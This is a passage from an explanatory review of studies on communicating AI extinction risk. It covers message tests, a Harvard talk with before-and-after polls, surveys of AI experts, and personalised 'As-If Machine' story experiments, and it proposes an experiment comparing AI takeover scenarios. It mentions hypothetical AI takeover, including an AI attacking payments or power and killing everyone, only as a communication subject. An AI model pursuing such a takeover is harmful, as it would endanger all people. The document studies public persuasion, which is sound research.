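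The message most like a story was one of the weakest. In a single sentence, someone described using AI as a therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average for the mental health theme rose to about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The subject of a message generally mattered more than how it was told. This suggests that better wording may not do much to make warnings about extinction more appealing, although one sentence leaves little room for a story.

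Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the result was poor because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They cite molecular disassembly by swarms of nanomachines as an example of something with no precedent in human experience. They admit that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and hadn't tested them on AI.

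A longer presentation seems to work better, at least with people who choose to attend. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of about 180 people answered surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

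The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. The experts had presumably heard the argument before, so they had less to react to in a single evening, and ten people are too few to say much about experts in general. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the argument works only on people who can't see its flaws.

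The event had no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results. The audience was also already unusually worried. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high. The event combined a general argument, objections and questions, so it can't show whether a takeover scenario persuaded anyone.

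AI researchers seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment more than the other safety readings they saw. Their concern rose very slightly afterwards, but not enough to establish that the readings had any effect.

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred technical pieces written for people like them to more philosophical ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since seen years of much more capable AI. It was also very small, and it measured how much the participants liked and agreed with each text, not whether they believed a particular account of how AI could kill everyone.

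### The As-If Machine

The most detailed recent experiments on making a distant danger feel real were about science funding and satellites. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in an imagined future. A participant answers questions about their circumstances. The program uses the answers to write an opening, predicts how the imagined future would affect that person and plans a plot. The participant then continues the story, and when they pause, the program suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

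The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training specialists. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

In the second experiment, 894 people went through the same procedure with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Here the ready-made story came from a NATO workshop. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt and what people thought the government should do about it. The table gives the advantage of the personalised story in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores normally vary:

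| Measure and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that the average person who wrote a personalised story scored higher than about 64% of those who read the ready-made one, and a difference of 0.54 means higher than about 71%.

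The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they reliably changed policy attitudes only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the first experiment, people who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes somewhat, while the rest hardly changed theirs. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the second experiment also used different, more sensitive policy questions.

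A personalised takeover story would probably have worked best before September 2026, when fewer people had an opinion about AI and extinction. The subject may now be more like science funding, and a story could make the danger feel closer without changing what people want governments to do. The Harvard results fit this, since the people who had heard least about the subject changed their views most.

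Absorption in the story mattered less than Green and Brock's theory might suggest. The people who felt most absorbed also felt closer to the risk and supported more action, but the personalised story didn't increase absorption beyond what the feeling of closeness explained. These are correlations, so it's uncertain what caused what. They suggest that a gripping plot may help a takeover scenario less than showing listeners what would happen to them.

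The satellite story did this partly by showing people how much they relied on satellites. Many hadn't realised that card payments might stop. An AI attack on payments or power would suit this method well, but it would fall far short of killing everyone. If everyone in a story dies within hours, readers can imagine very little of their own lives in it.

Specific details both helped and hurt. Participants in the first experiment named the 14-month wait as one of both the best and worst things about the story. It made the cuts concrete but gave people a specific claim to reject. Some thought no cancer patient would wait that long, and others accepted the wait but doubted that funding cuts had caused it. In the second experiment, 29 of the 78 people who gave a substantive criticism said the story was implausible. One called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

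Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that more specific stories are not always more credible. But complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where the stories changed attitudes more. A story can persuade a group on average even if some listeners object to a detail or to the whole premise. Complaints that a takeover scenario is science fiction may therefore be a poor guide to how it affected everyone else.

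Some participants also became so interested in their own troubles that they stopped thinking about the policy. Others complained that the satellite story described the disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security would have prevented it. A takeover story that focuses on one family could have the same faults, and listeners might remember the deaths but not why the AI wanted to kill anyone.

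Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program can make a false danger feel as close as a real one. It adds no evidence that the danger is real. They asked their questions right after the writing, so nobody knows whether the effects last.

### The comparison still missing

No published experiment seems to compare pandemic and nanotechnology versions of the same AI takeover. The closest evidence comes from students who imagined symptoms in 1985 and Americans who chose between messages in 2025. Neither group read a takeover scenario.

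Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Two groups could read stories with the same AI, the same length and the same ending, but different weapons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. For a modest difference of 0.2 that comes to 392, or nearly 800 people in all, fewer than took part in either As-If Machine experiment. Another 392 could read a version that names no weapon and says only that the AI would find a way.
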